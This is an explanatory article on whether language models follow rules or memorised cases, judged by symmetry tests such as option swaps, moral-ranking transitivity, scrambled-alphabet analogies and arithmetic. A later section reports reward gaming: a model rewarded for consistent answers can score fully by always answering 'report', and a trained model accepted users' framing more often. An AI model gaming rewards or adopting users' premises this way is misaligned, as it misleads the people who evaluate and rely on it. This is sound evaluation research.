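A single small dip is enough to fail, which makes the figure hard to interpret. The lowest score, 10.1%, belonged to a base version of GLM-4.5, which was not trained as an assistant. Yet its choices followed the quality of the outcomes closely overall, with a significant trend in 87.4% of the sets. The researchers scored it by its exact probabilities instead of by counting answers, so even a tiny dip would have counted as a failure. The highest score, 80.1%, belonged to Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, which had the fewest significant trends, at 58%.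 A model also passes if it rejects every version of an outcome, however good.

Reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models, in one case from 25.3% to 58.2%, but lowered the GLM-4.5 assistant's score from 79.5% to 70.7%. Scores also varied by subject. With reasoning on, models averaged 89% on outcomes about life and species but only 39% on personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in their training data. That would fit a model that has learned several people's orderings.

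### Ranking seven moral principles

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) applied stricter tests of transitivity to moral choices. The model had to say which of two situations was morally worse. Each situation was a short description of wrongdoing that violated one of seven principles, such as physical care, fairness or loyalty. In one, a woman throws her cat across the room for scratching the furniture. In another, an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year.

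Seven principles make 21 pairs. The researchers had six sets of descriptions, showed each set in two orders and tested five models, which gives 60 sets of 21 choices. They read the probabilities of "1" and "2" directly from the model's first token, so random sampling couldn't cause a violation. They then checked each set against three patterns:

| Pattern | Requirement | Sets that fit |
|---|---|---|
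| One weak ranking | At least 50% for the higher-ranked violation in every pair | 36 of 60 |
| One decisive ranking | At least 90% in every pair | 8 of 60 |
| Mixture of rankings | Probabilities that drawing from several rankings could produce | 13 of 60 |

A mixture of rankings can't fit every set of answers. If a model is certain that cruelty is worse than cheating and that cheating is worse than disloyalty, every ranking in the mixture must rank cruelty as worse than disloyalty. The model must then be certain about that pair too, so no mixture fits if it answers 50/50.

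The models' answers fit a ranking in 36 of 60 sets, far more than chance would produce, though Wasson and colleagues stress how often the models failed. Only 5,040 of the 2,097,152 ways to answer 21 questions fit a ranking (0.24%), so coin tosses would be expected to produce a ranking in about one set in 400. GPT-5.2 did best, with a weak ranking in 10 of its 12 sets and a decisive one in 6. The failures are hard to judge by number alone, because a pair at 51% can break a ranking as easily as one at 99%.

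In 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing which situation came first changed the ranking or, where no ranking fitted, the violations. This measure is also strict, because one close pair crossing 50% counts as a change. But some of the changes were large. In Grok's fourth set, physical care fell from first place to sixth, and 18 of the 21 pairs changed places.

A model can produce a perfectly transitive ranking without reading the situations. Suppose the tester keeps the principles in a fixed list and always shows the earlier one in each pair first. A model that always answers "1" will then produce a ranking identical to the list, and reversing the presentation order will reverse the ranking. Transitivity within one order is therefore weak evidence of a preference unless the ranking stays the same when the options are swapped.

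### How averaging made a tidy ranking

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 sets, as many studies do. The averages for four of the five models fitted both a single weak ranking and a mixture. All four put physical care first and loyalty last, as most people do. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the individual sets. Gemini's average fitted a mixture, although none of its 12 sets did.

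A small made-up example with two sets and three kinds of wrongdoing shows how this can happen:

| | Cruelty worse than cheating | Cheating worse than disloyalty | Cruelty worse than disloyalty | Ranking, worst first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Set 1** | 40% | 90% | 90% | cheating, cruelty, disloyalty |
| **Set 2** | 90% | 40% | 90% | cruelty, disloyalty, cheating |
| **Average** | 65% | 65% | 90% | cruelty, cheating, disloyalty |

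The average gives a sensible ranking that the model used in neither set.

If several sets of probabilities each fit a mixture, their average must fit one too, because it amounts to drawing from all their rankings. Sets that don't fit a mixture can also have an average that does. For example, probabilities of 100%, 100% and 50% in the three columns don't fit, and neither do 0%, 0% and 50%, but they average to 50% in every column, which does. With single rankings, the average can likewise fit when the sets don't, but it can also fail to fit when they all do.

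Physical care came first or second in 28 of the 36 sets with a ranking, so the models still tended to treat violations of it as serious. But the descriptions may explain this just as well as the principle does, because human raters had judged the physical-care violation worse than the loyalty violation in every set.

Averaging the two orders of one question removes a model's bias toward an option because of its position, which is why Mazeika and colleagues did it, but averaging across different stories combines the answers to different questions. Wasson and colleagues did both at once, so their result doesn't show how much each kind of averaging contributed. They also tested the models only with reasoning turned off, and reasoning might make the rankings more or less stable.

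### Several rankings in one model

Cycles can also come from combining rankings that are each consistent, a paradox voting theorists have known about for centuries. Suppose a model uses the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often. It will choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) propose that something like this happens in language models. They had seven open models compare 50 items in each of four areas: jokes, people in Moral Machine dilemmas, the populations of US cities and the half-lives of isotopes. In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, the executive before an old woman, and the old woman before the athlete.

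Chawla and colleagues' main test uses a stricter condition than the absence of cycles. If a model picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. The models broke this condition more often than chance would explain, even when the wording and order stayed the same. The researchers conclude that no single noisy ranking explains the choices.

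That conclusion holds if every option has the same amount of noise, but the utilities in the 2025 study allow it to differ between options. Suppose a model nearly always prefers $500 to $10, but its liking for a pet parrot varies widely. It might pick $10 over the parrot 52% of the time and $500 over the parrot only 56% of the time. This breaks the stricter condition, although the model has a single ranking, with $500 first, $10 second and the parrot third. A cycle like the one with the athlete is better evidence against a single ranking.

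Mixtures of up to five rankings also predicted left-out choices as well as or better than a single ranking in most cases. The gains were largest for half-lives and moral dilemmas, and small or absent for jokes and cities. But a model can have several rankings without having several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B seemed to have one ranking of cities that put Denver third and another that put it 41st. Denver is actually 19th, so these rankings differ on a matter of fact, not values.

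Some of the rankings may also reflect the wording of particular prompts, because the researchers fitted the mixtures to pooled answers from four prompts and both option orders.

### What would count as a table?

For addition, a rule computes the answer from the digits. The nearest equivalent for preferences is a single ordering that all the choices follow. The 500 outcomes in the 2025 study form 124,750 pairs, and 500 utilities are enough to determine which option should win in each pair, whatever the wording. A table of cases would instead store answers to particular wordings, so the answer to "$3,000 or a car" would have no connection with the answer to "a car or $3,000".

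Asking a model for a price is one way to test whether a single ordering produced its choices. GPT-4o's choices imply that it values a car at between $1,000 and $10,000. If one ordering produced those choices, the model should also name a price in that range when asked what the car is worth to it. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether one set of utilities fits a model's answers in every question format, including dollar amounts, and reports that it does not.

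Lichtenstein and Slovic's student would also have failed that test, yet he chose the same bet three times and priced the other one higher three times. He seems to have had one steady ordering for choosing and another for pricing. A model might have a separate ordering for each format, or for each wording. It is unclear how many it can have before they are just a table of reactions.

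## What a failed test shows

Lichtenstein and Slovic's student broke a symmetry all three times, but his answers don't show whether he had two steady orderings or a collection of separate reactions. The same question remains open whenever a model fails a symmetry test.

If the symmetry holds and the model's answer changes anyway, at least one of the two answers is not what the rule would give. If the change recurs when the tester repeats both versions, the model's answers to those inputs don't consistently match the rule. A company that uses the model to judge essays can act on that result without knowing the cause. But it needs to know the cause to predict where else the model will fail or to fix the problem, and a case table is only one possible cause.

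### Seven other explanations

| Explanation | Pattern it predicts | Cheapest check |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips | Different pairs fail on each run | Ask both versions several times |
| Position bias in giving the answer | Flips lean toward one position or label | Remove the options and ask for the answer in words |
| A rule too long to carry out reliably | Failures increase with the number of steps | Run the same test on shorter questions |
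| Extra work added by the change | The original is usually right and the altered version wrong | Add the same work to both versions |
| A misread question | Wrong answers are right answers to another question | Read the wrong answers |
| Near-indifference | Flips occur only between options of nearly equal value | Improve one option and ask again |
| A symmetry that does not hold | Careful people change their answers too, and can explain why | Show a few people both versions side by side |

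Repeating the questions is a sensible first step, because in a small sample slips can look like most of the other patterns. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* gave seven models 12 reasoning problems and asked each one ten times because the answers varied. Checking for position bias takes little extra work. *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* had models choose among three objects, found that the order affected the choice, and so asked every question in all six orders and averaged the results. A tester looking for the cause of a failure should also keep the six answers separate, because the average hides the bias.

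Shorter questions produce fewer mismatches because errors accumulate over the steps of a calculation, as with the close carries in 100-digit sums. At the same 1% error rate, sums with only two close carries would produce a mismatch in about 4% of pairs instead of 29%. A case table has no steps, so there is no reason to expect fewer mismatches from it on shorter questions. Long calculations can also produce persistent violations if the model gets the same step wrong every time.

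To test whether order matters for sums written in letters, the tester can compare a letter sum with its swapped version instead of comparing letters with digits. Both versions require decoding, so decoding can't easily explain a difference between them.

A wrong answer often shows how the model misread the question. If a basket holds 9 apples and 4 pears, and a model asked how many more apples than pears there are answers 9, it has probably just counted the apples. But almost any wrong answer would be correct for some other question, so the tester should list the likely misreadings before looking at the results.

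Suppose a model is offered a kayak and a parrot and picks whichever is listed first. If it is nearly indifferent between them, adding $100 to the kayak should be enough to make it choose the kayak in both orders. If the tester adds $10,000 and the model still picks whichever is listed first, near-indifference is no longer a plausible explanation.

The last check matters most for disputed moral symmetries, such as treating acts and omissions alike, where the people consulted may disagree too. Several of these causes can also act together, so finding a position bias, for example, doesn't rule out that the model has learned a table of cases.

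### The inference in numbers

Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to have learned a case table or a rule with slips, and then finds one persistent violation. The tester estimates that a table would produce such a violation with probability 0.6 and a rule with slips with probability 0.1. The violation is six times as likely under the table, so even odds become 6 to 1, and the table's probability rises from 50% to 86%.

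Now add a third explanation, a rule with a biased readout. This model works out the right answer but has a bias when it turns that answer into a choice of option. If it would produce the violation with probability 0.5, and all three explanations start out equally likely, the table's probability is

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1 + 0.5) = 0.5

The table is still six times as likely as the rule with slips, but it is now no more likely than the two kinds of rule combined. Part of the fall from 86% comes from the starting odds, because giving the three explanations equal starting probabilities puts two-thirds of the total on rules. If the table keeps its original half and the two rules split the other half equally, the table ends up at 67%.

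More violations of the same kind hardly help. If the tester finds a second one on an unrelated question, and the same probabilities apply, the table rises only from 50% to 58%, since the biased readout predicts the second violation almost as well. A different check is worth much more. Suppose the tester removes the options and asks for the answer in words:

| How the model gets its answer | Probability after one violation | Chance that the violation survives without options | Probability if it survives | Probability if it disappears |
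|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case table | 50% | 0.9 | 84% | 11% |
| Rule with slips | 8% | 0.5 | 8% | 9% |
| Rule with a biased readout | 42% | 0.1 | 8% | 80% |

These probabilities are invented, and real ones are hard to estimate. One way to estimate them is to run the test on systems whose workings are known. SymPy follows explicit rules but failed most of the complicated algebra problems, so failing that test is weak evidence against a rule. Random names made no difference to the planning program Scorpion Maidu, so a model that fails on renamed puzzles differs from that kind of program, though the difference could be in how the model reads the names.

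Yan and colleagues' argument about addition allows only two explanations, rule-following and pattern matching, so any evidence against one counts in favor of the other.

### Competence and performance

In most of the rival explanations, the model has the rule but something prevents it from showing this. Cognitive scientists call what a system knows its *competence* and what it actually does its *performance*. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction to explain why fluent speakers still make mistakes. An English speaker who says "swimmed" usually knows the right form, and one who gets lost in a long sentence may have run out of working memory. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applied the distinction to machines, mainly to networks that recognize images.

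The obvious objection is that a model's defenders can excuse any failure this way, by saying that the model had learned the rule but something prevented it from using it. If they don't name the obstacle, nobody can show that they are wrong.

Firestone's examples suggest a way to test the excuse. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they might just have poor control of their hands. So psychologists used a test that needs no hand control. Infants watched puppet shows in which an object either rested on a surface or floated in the air, and they stared longer at the floating object. Firestone concludes that the infants had known about gravity all along.

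The same approach can also show that an excuse for failure is inadequate. Chimpanzees that grow up around people don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. To get around this, researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky with a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, so the vocal tract alone couldn't explain the failure.

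An excuse for a failed test is testable if it names an obstacle that the tester can remove without also supplying the missing rule. If the excuse is right, removing the obstacle should reduce the failure, and the obstacle should also cause errors in tasks that don't need the rule, such as decoding letters without adding them.

Firestone describes one machine failure that held up under such scrutiny. Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to tell whether two shapes were the same or different, and all nine performed at or near chance. People needed six examples for one of these problems, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. It is hard to blame the test for these networks' failure, because the pictures were simple, there were only two possible answers, and even ducklings can learn to tell same from different. Firestone accepts that a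 still more generous test might change this conclusion.

The answer format can be an obstacle too. Some image networks confidently label meaningless patterns as a "crossword puzzle" or an "armadillo", which no person would do spontaneously. But these networks can't answer "none of these". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the networks' labels, they chose the same labels as the networks more often than chance would predict. A model that has to choose between saving a man and saving a woman is similarly restricted.

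### Letter strings in a scrambled alphabet

A dispute about letter puzzles shows how hard it can be to remove an obstacle without supplying the rule. In one such puzzle, "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", and the solver must change "i j k l" in the same way. Most people answer "i j k m". In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did better than college students on most types of these puzzles, and concluded that it had an emergent ability to reason by analogy.

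Damian Hodel and Jevin West replied in *Response* (2023) that the test might measure how well GPT-3 could reproduce its training data. They scrambled the alphabet and used larger steps between letters, and GPT-3 did much worse than people. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this more systematically by moving between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet, or replacing the letters with symbols, and printing the new alphabet in each question. On the simplest puzzles, people averaged 75% across all the alphabets, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models got worse as the alphabets became less familiar. On harder puzzles, people did badly too, and the contrast was weaker.

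Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) argued in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that solving a puzzle in a scrambled alphabet requires working out each letter's position in the list, which is hard for language models because they are bad at counting. They gave the puzzles to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It solved 70 of 120, about as well as people did.

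The journal version, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), adds controls. GPT-4 without code solved 21.7% of the puzzles. The version with code solved 22.5% when the researchers told it not to use code, so the code made the difference. Letting GPT-4 reason in words helped, but not enough to match people. When asked directly how far apart two letters were in the scrambled alphabet, GPT-4 was right only 10.8% of the time. Webb and colleagues take this as further evidence that counting was the obstacle.

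One set of errors supports the counting explanation particularly well. In ten puzzles, the model had to extend a sequence by skipping a letter. It got nine wrong because it assumed that no letter was skipped instead of using code to measure the gap. In the tenth, it measured the gap and answered correctly.

Misreadings explain some of the other errors. In one puzzle, "x k l y w" becomes "x y l k w". The intended rule is to sort the letters into the order of the scrambled alphabet, but swapping the second and fourth letters gives the same result here and a different answer for the next string. GPT-4 followed a valid alternative rule of this kind in 23 of the 50 puzzles it got wrong with code. Lewis and Mitchell found such rules in 39% of people's errors, 22% of GPT-4's errors without code and 6% of GPT-3's.

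Lewis and Mitchell rejected the counting explanation, arguing that the solver doesn't need to know that b is the sixth letter, only what "next" and "previous" mean in the alphabet provided. In their earlier check, GPT-4 had named the next letter correctly every time and the previous letter at least 97% of the time. They also objected that the code turned the puzzle into a familiar one about numbers, such as changing 5 6 7 8 to 5 6 7 9. If the model could only find the pattern in numbers, the code had done more than get around a difficulty with counting. Webb and colleagues answered that people also solve unfamiliar problems by translating them into familiar ones, and that GPT-4 chose this translation itself.

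The two checks on GPT-4 measure different skills. Naming the letter after b when asked is easier than noticing, without a hint, that one letter in a puzzle comes right after another. GPT-4 could apparently do the first but not the second. The underlying disagreement between the two sides is whether noticing the relation is mere counting or part of seeing the analogy, and more accuracy figures won't settle it.

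Counting also doesn't explain another result from Lewis and Mitchell, who used grids of digits with one cell missing. When they moved the gap from the bottom right corner to a random cell, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose from 72% to 77%. In a separate check, GPT-4 found the gap nine times out of nine. Perhaps a model that writes from left to right is better at continuing a pattern than at filling a gap in it, but that new explanation would need its own test.

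Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues took up the question with 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four models, in *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024). These are the shares of puzzles that some of them solved:

| | Latin alphabet | Greek alphabet | List of symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
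| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |

Claude 3.5 could find the letters before and after a given letter about equally well in all three alphabets, yet it solved fewer puzzles in the unfamiliar ones. This is evidence against a simple inability to find letters. All the models could copy a repetition, such as doubling the last letter, in every alphabet, but they had trouble when a puzzle depended on the order of an unfamiliar list. This pattern fits the view of Webb and colleagues that the general ability to see an analogy was intact. Stevenson and colleagues also limited the models to ten tokens per answer, which left no room for written working and may have been another obstacle.

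Newer models have mostly overtaken the original claim. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five of them the scrambled-alphabet puzzles from the study by Webb and colleagues:

| Model | Adjacent letters | Every second letter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
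| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

People had scored 51.5% on the harder set. GPT-5.4 solved 89.3% of the easier puzzles with its reasoning effort set to low. This result supported the explanation that some of its earlier failures at that setting came from too little reasoning.

GLM-5.3 and Qwen did worst on the harder puzzles where they had to repair a sequence with one wrong letter, solving 7% and 3% of them. On these puzzles, GPT-4's wrong answers had most often followed another valid rule. Long and colleagues accepted only the intended answer and didn't sort the errors, so some of the low scores may come from answers that followed a different valid rule. Their results also can't show what GPT-4 was missing in 2024, because a later model may have gained the ability to see these analogies or only the ability to keep track of a scrambled list.

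### People fail these tests too

Comparing models with people is useful only if the comparison is based on how people actually perform. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner warns against "anthropofabulation", judging other minds against an inflated idea of human competence. A tester who expects perfect symmetry from a model should check whether people achieve it.

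Moral philosophers can fail symmetry tests, since the order in which they read scenarios affects their judgments. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral scenarios in different orders. In a well-known pair, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone intervenes. In one scenario, the person can flip a switch that diverts the trolley, killing one person. In the other, they can push a man in front of it. People who read about the push first tend to judge the switch about as harshly. Those who read about the switch first more often accept it and still condemn the push. The order effects were about as large for the philosophers as for the comparison groups.

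Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, tested whether philosophers show order effects because they answer too quickly. They made philosophers wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the scenario. The order effects didn't shrink, and neither did the effect of wording in a version of Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem.

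In the 2012 study, the order of the scenarios also changed which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterward. Some of them may have fitted the principle to the verdicts they had just given, so we can't assume they were applying principles they already held. The comparison therefore shows that human experts can fail in this way too, but it doesn't show that a model with order effects has a hidden rule.

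Arithmetic is a clearer case, because educated adults undoubtedly know the rule. They know that 4×7 equals 7×4 and could find the answer by adding four sevens. Yet Rickard and Bourne (1996) note in *Some Tests of an Identical Elements Model of Basic Arithmetic Skills* that adults typically retrieve such answers from memory instead of calculating them.

Rickard and colleagues (1994), in *On the Cognitive Structure of Basic Arithmetic Skills*, studied how people store these facts by having college students practice some problems for hours and then testing them on altered versions. Practice on 4×7 carried over strongly to 7×4, which took only about 80 milliseconds longer. Practice on the matching division problem, 4×_=28, gave little or no help with 4×7. In the 1996 study, students who had practiced only the division did no better on the multiplication than on problems they hadn't practiced.

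The results suggest that the students have a table with one entry for 4, 7 and "multiply", whatever the order of the numbers, and separate entries for division. Such a table passes the swap test, but the students would still have failed some pairs because they got about 3% of multiplication problems wrong during practice. If slips at that rate were independent, up to 6% of swapped pairs would have exactly one right answer. A tester who used the simple argument would take those failures as evidence of a table. The students do seem to have a table, but they also know the rule, and the failures would have come from slips.

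The students' wrong answers are much better evidence. A student who had practiced 4×_=24, where the answer is 6, might later see 6×_=24 and answer 6 again instead of 4. Rickard and Bourne counted 116 errors on division problems that shared a product with a practiced one. In 57 of them (49%), the student gave the answer to the practiced problem, compared with about 14% expected by chance.

Slips and position bias don't explain why wrong answers would match the answer to a similar, familiar problem. Testers can look for the same pattern in models by changing the numbers in a well-known problem. If the correct answer is that Omar, who has 260 toys, has 120 bouncy balls, but a model answers 14, it has probably recalled the answer to the original problem about Sophie.

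## What a passed test shows

The students who seemed to store 4×7 and 7×4 as one fact could fail a swap test only by making a careless mistake. A computer program can also store each pair of additions, such as 27+35 and 35+27, as one fact. It puts the smaller number first, then looks up the answer in a table with one entry for each of the 5,050 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, ignoring order. Because it changes 35+27 to 27+35 before the lookup, the program never violates commutativity, although it has no procedure for adding.

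The program would pass even if someone filled its table with random numbers, because the two orders would still match every time. If every entry were 0, it would get only one of the 10,000 sums right (0+0) and still pass all 4,950 swap tests.

A pass is evidence against a table with separate and partly faulty entries for the two orders. A pass can't distinguish a rule from a sorted table, or a good table from a useless one.

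### A table for every conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case of this idea, a machine that holds a typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers have listed every conversation of up to an hour in which the machine's replies make sense. When the user types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the user replies, it does the same with the three sentences so far, and so on. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it always answers sensibly.

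Any test of limited length has a finite number of possible questions, so a large enough table could hold the right answer to every version of each one, including the control items. Therefore, no set of answers can logically rule out a table.

Block considers the objection that the table would be too large to build. He uses a rough figure of 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences. An hour's conversation might contain 100 of them, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, and one imaginable counterexample is enough to refute a definition.

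A language model is a real system of limited size, so the objection is much stronger here. There are about 5 × 10³⁹ different sums of two numbers with up to 20 digits, and a model with a trillion (10¹²) parameters can't store more than a tiny fraction of them. If it gets randomly chosen sums of that length right, it must be working them out somehow.

Block points out that the table could be shrunk, for instance by merging conversations that start the same way, and he thinks this would not make the machine more intelligent. In arithmetic, though, the best way to shrink the table is to use the rule itself, since column addition needs only the 100 digit sums and a method for carrying.

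*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, argues that Block's machine reveals its lack of intelligence through its linguistic behavior, not its inner process. If that is right, a good enough test could detect this lack without looking inside the machine.

### Training on every version

A developer can get a model to pass a symmetry test without the model learning the rule in at least four ways: put every version of each question in the training data, convert all versions to a single form, build the symmetry into the system, or reward consistent answers. Some of these also make the model more accurate.

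*Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) trained three models on logic problems plus a copy of each problem with its premises shuffled. Adding the shuffled copies raised Llama 3 8B's average accuracy across three sets of problems from 62.9% to 70.7% with the premises in their original order, and from 61.8% to 69.0% with the premises shuffled. Shuffling also helped when the researchers compared models after the same number of training steps, so extra data doesn't explain the gain.

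The gap between the two orders was small and grew from 1.1 to 1.7 points, so a test that only compared the orders would have missed the improvement. It would also have passed a model that had learned almost nothing. After ordinary training on one set of problems with four possible answers, Mistral 7B scored 25.15% in the original order and 25.05% in the shuffled order, about what guessing would produce.

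Yao, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *Your Language Model May Think Too Rigidly*, trained Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic problems that took two or three steps to solve. For their own method, they added copies with the statements reordered and irrelevant statements mixed in. They then tested the models on problems with up to four steps. These are the shares of problems solved:

| Training data | Steps | Statements in the order of the solution | Random order | Reversed |
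|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 3 | 79.5% | 10.5% | 5.5% |
| Originals only | 4 | 32.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| With altered copies | 3 | 88.5% | 85.5% | 86.0% |
| With altered copies | 4 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 41.0% |

The altered copies nearly removed the effect of order, even on four-step problems, which were longer than any in the training data. But the model's accuracy fell from about 87% on three-step problems to 39% on four-step problems. If every step had the same chance of going wrong, accuracy would have fallen only to about 83%. Longer problems may also involve larger numbers, which could explain some of the drop. Even so, the model's insensitivity to order carried over to longer problems much better than its accuracy did.

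### Sorting, forcing and averaging

The sorted addition table is an example of canonicalization, in which a program converts every version of a question to one standard form before answering it. A developer could do the same with quiz options by putting them in alphabetical order before the model sees them. Suppose the model always picks the first option. In a dilemma with the options "report" and "stay silent", it will always choose "report", whatever order the tester uses. The sorting hides the model's position bias from the swap test, which would otherwise have exposed it, and turns that bias into a preference for options that come first alphabetically.

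McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024), in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, built the symmetry into the model's calculations. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, gets information about order from each token's position number and from the restriction that a token can draw information only from itself and the tokens before it. Their method, set-based prompting, restarts the position numbers for each option and stops the options from drawing on one another. The text after the options draws on all of them through a weighted sum, which doesn't depend on the order of its terms. They prove that the flip rate is therefore zero.

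The proof covers any transformer, however weak. McIlroy-Young and colleagues applied the method to several, including GPT-2, and it did not generally improve their accuracy. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, they compared accuracy under the method with accuracy under each of the 24 orders of the options. With the method, the Llama 2 models scored within or above the middle half of their 24 results, while Llama 3 scored about as low as it did with its worst order.

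A follow-up, *Order Independence With Finetuning* (Brown and McIlroy, 2025), trained Llama 2 7B on MMLU questions in the order-free format. When the training pushed the right answer above the wrong ones by a set margin, the model scored higher on another benchmark than it had before training, even when the earlier score counted a question as correct if the model got it right in either of two orders. When the training only made the right answer more probable, accuracy fell. The flip rate stayed at zero in both cases, so a swap test would have given both models a perfect score despite their difference in accuracy.

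Another option is to average the model's answers over many versions of a question, without changing the model. *Test-Time Symmetrization* (Tahmasebi and Weber, 2026) studies this method mainly on questions about networks of connected points, where renumbering the points changes nothing. The average over all the versions is the same whichever version the user starts with. A network of 20 points has about 2 × 10¹⁸ numberings, far too many to try, but Tahmasebi and Weber prove that a random sample can approximate the full average, with a sample size that needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of versions.

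In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B counted the connections in networks of 24 points, with each network written in 16 ways. It got all 16 versions right for only 6% of the networks, and a single random version right 38% of the time. A majority vote over the 16 versions was right for 92% of the networks. A tester who saw only the votes would greatly overestimate the model's consistency.

Voting can also strengthen a mistake. Tahmasebi and Weber note that averaging cannot remove a bias that is the same for every version of a question. If a model gives the same wrong answer to 60% of the versions, a vote over 15 random versions will be wrong about 79% of the time. Something similar happened when models had to say whether small networks contained a loop. On networks without one, a single answer was a wrong "yes" 48% of the time, and a vote over the rewritten versions was wrong 62% of the time.

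### Steadier verdicts without better judgment

A model rewarded for giving matching answers can get the full reward by answering "report" to every dilemma. In October 2026, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (*Consistency Is Not Validity*) tried a different reward. They trained a small Google model, Gemma-4 4B, to argue well about moral dilemmas, hoping it would also judge them better.

They took 156 dilemmas from four novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Moby-Dick*, and used a logic program to check that each one, as encoded, contained two duties that nobody could fulfill together. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments from each of five ethical viewpoints, such as utilitarianism and care ethics. Within each set of eight, it picked the better argument in all 28 pairs, judging each pair in both orders. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Arguments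 that won more comparisons earned a higher reward.

The researchers then tested the model on material it had not trained on: moral dilemmas with two options, 1,391 posts asking for personal advice, and 709 fables whose moral it had to pick from five choices. They also tried the untrained model with four worked examples in the prompt, either chosen at random or written to counter the weakness being tested.

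| | Before training | After training | Untrained, random examples | Untrained, targeted examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order flips, ambiguous dilemmas | 14.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| Order flips, clear dilemmas | 1.2% | 0.7% | 4.4% | 0.9% |
| Sided with the narrator | 45.3% | 44.0% | 48.8% | 26.8% |
| Accepted the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 81.4% | 29.0% |
| Right moral for the fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | not compared | not compared |

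Training cut the order flips on ambiguous dilemmas by more than half and made the model's advice much more direct. But the model sided with the narrator about as often as before, accepted the user's framing more often and did slightly worse on the fables. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues conclude that a developer can improve consistency under reordering without improving moral judgment. They suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts adopts the user's premise because it is the easiest one available.

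The advice posts came in an original version and one told from the other side, and the model often sided with whoever was telling the story, which is also a broken symmetry. Training had made the model more consistent under reordering, but it remained just as unreliable when the narrator changed. The improvement didn't extend to every kind of reordering either. On pairs of arguments written by people, the model's flip rate rose from 29.9% to 38.5% after training.

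The flip rate may have fallen from 14.3% to 6.6% without any change in order effects. The model ran at temperature 0.7, so some of the flips were probably noise. A model that chose its favored option 92% of the time in either order would flip on about 15% of dilemmas. If training made it more decisive, so that it chose that option 97% of the time, the rate would fall to about 6%.

The four examples show how easily a model can improve its score. Even random examples reduced flips on ambiguous dilemmas more than training did. But they also led the model to call 103 of 587 clear dilemmas irresolvable, up from 5, and a model that called every dilemma irresolvable would never flip. The targeted examples did make the model side with the narrator less, so consistency and judgment can improve together, but acceptance of the user's framing rose to 29%.

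That last measure is unreliable because the model graded its own replies. A larger model scored the same replies at 54.3% before training and 58.6% after, so the measure supports little beyond the direction of the change. Each fable has a single official moral, which a thoughtful reader might dispute. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also trained only one size of model and ran each version once. Two variants of the training, one with artificial dilemmas and one that also rewarded the model's private reasoning, produced models that had similar flip rates and sided with the narrator more often.

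### Making a pass harder to get

For addition, we can work out which combinations of checks a faulty system would pass. *Regroup* checks that (a+b)+c equals a+(b+c). *Shift* checks that moving 1 from one number to the other leaves the sum unchanged, so 27+35 must equal 28+34.

| System | Swap | Regroup | a + 0 = a | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted table of random numbers | passes | fails | fails | fails |
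| Always answers 0 | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| Always gives the larger number | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Adds but never carries from the ones column | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Sorted table of correct sums | passes | passes | passes | passes |

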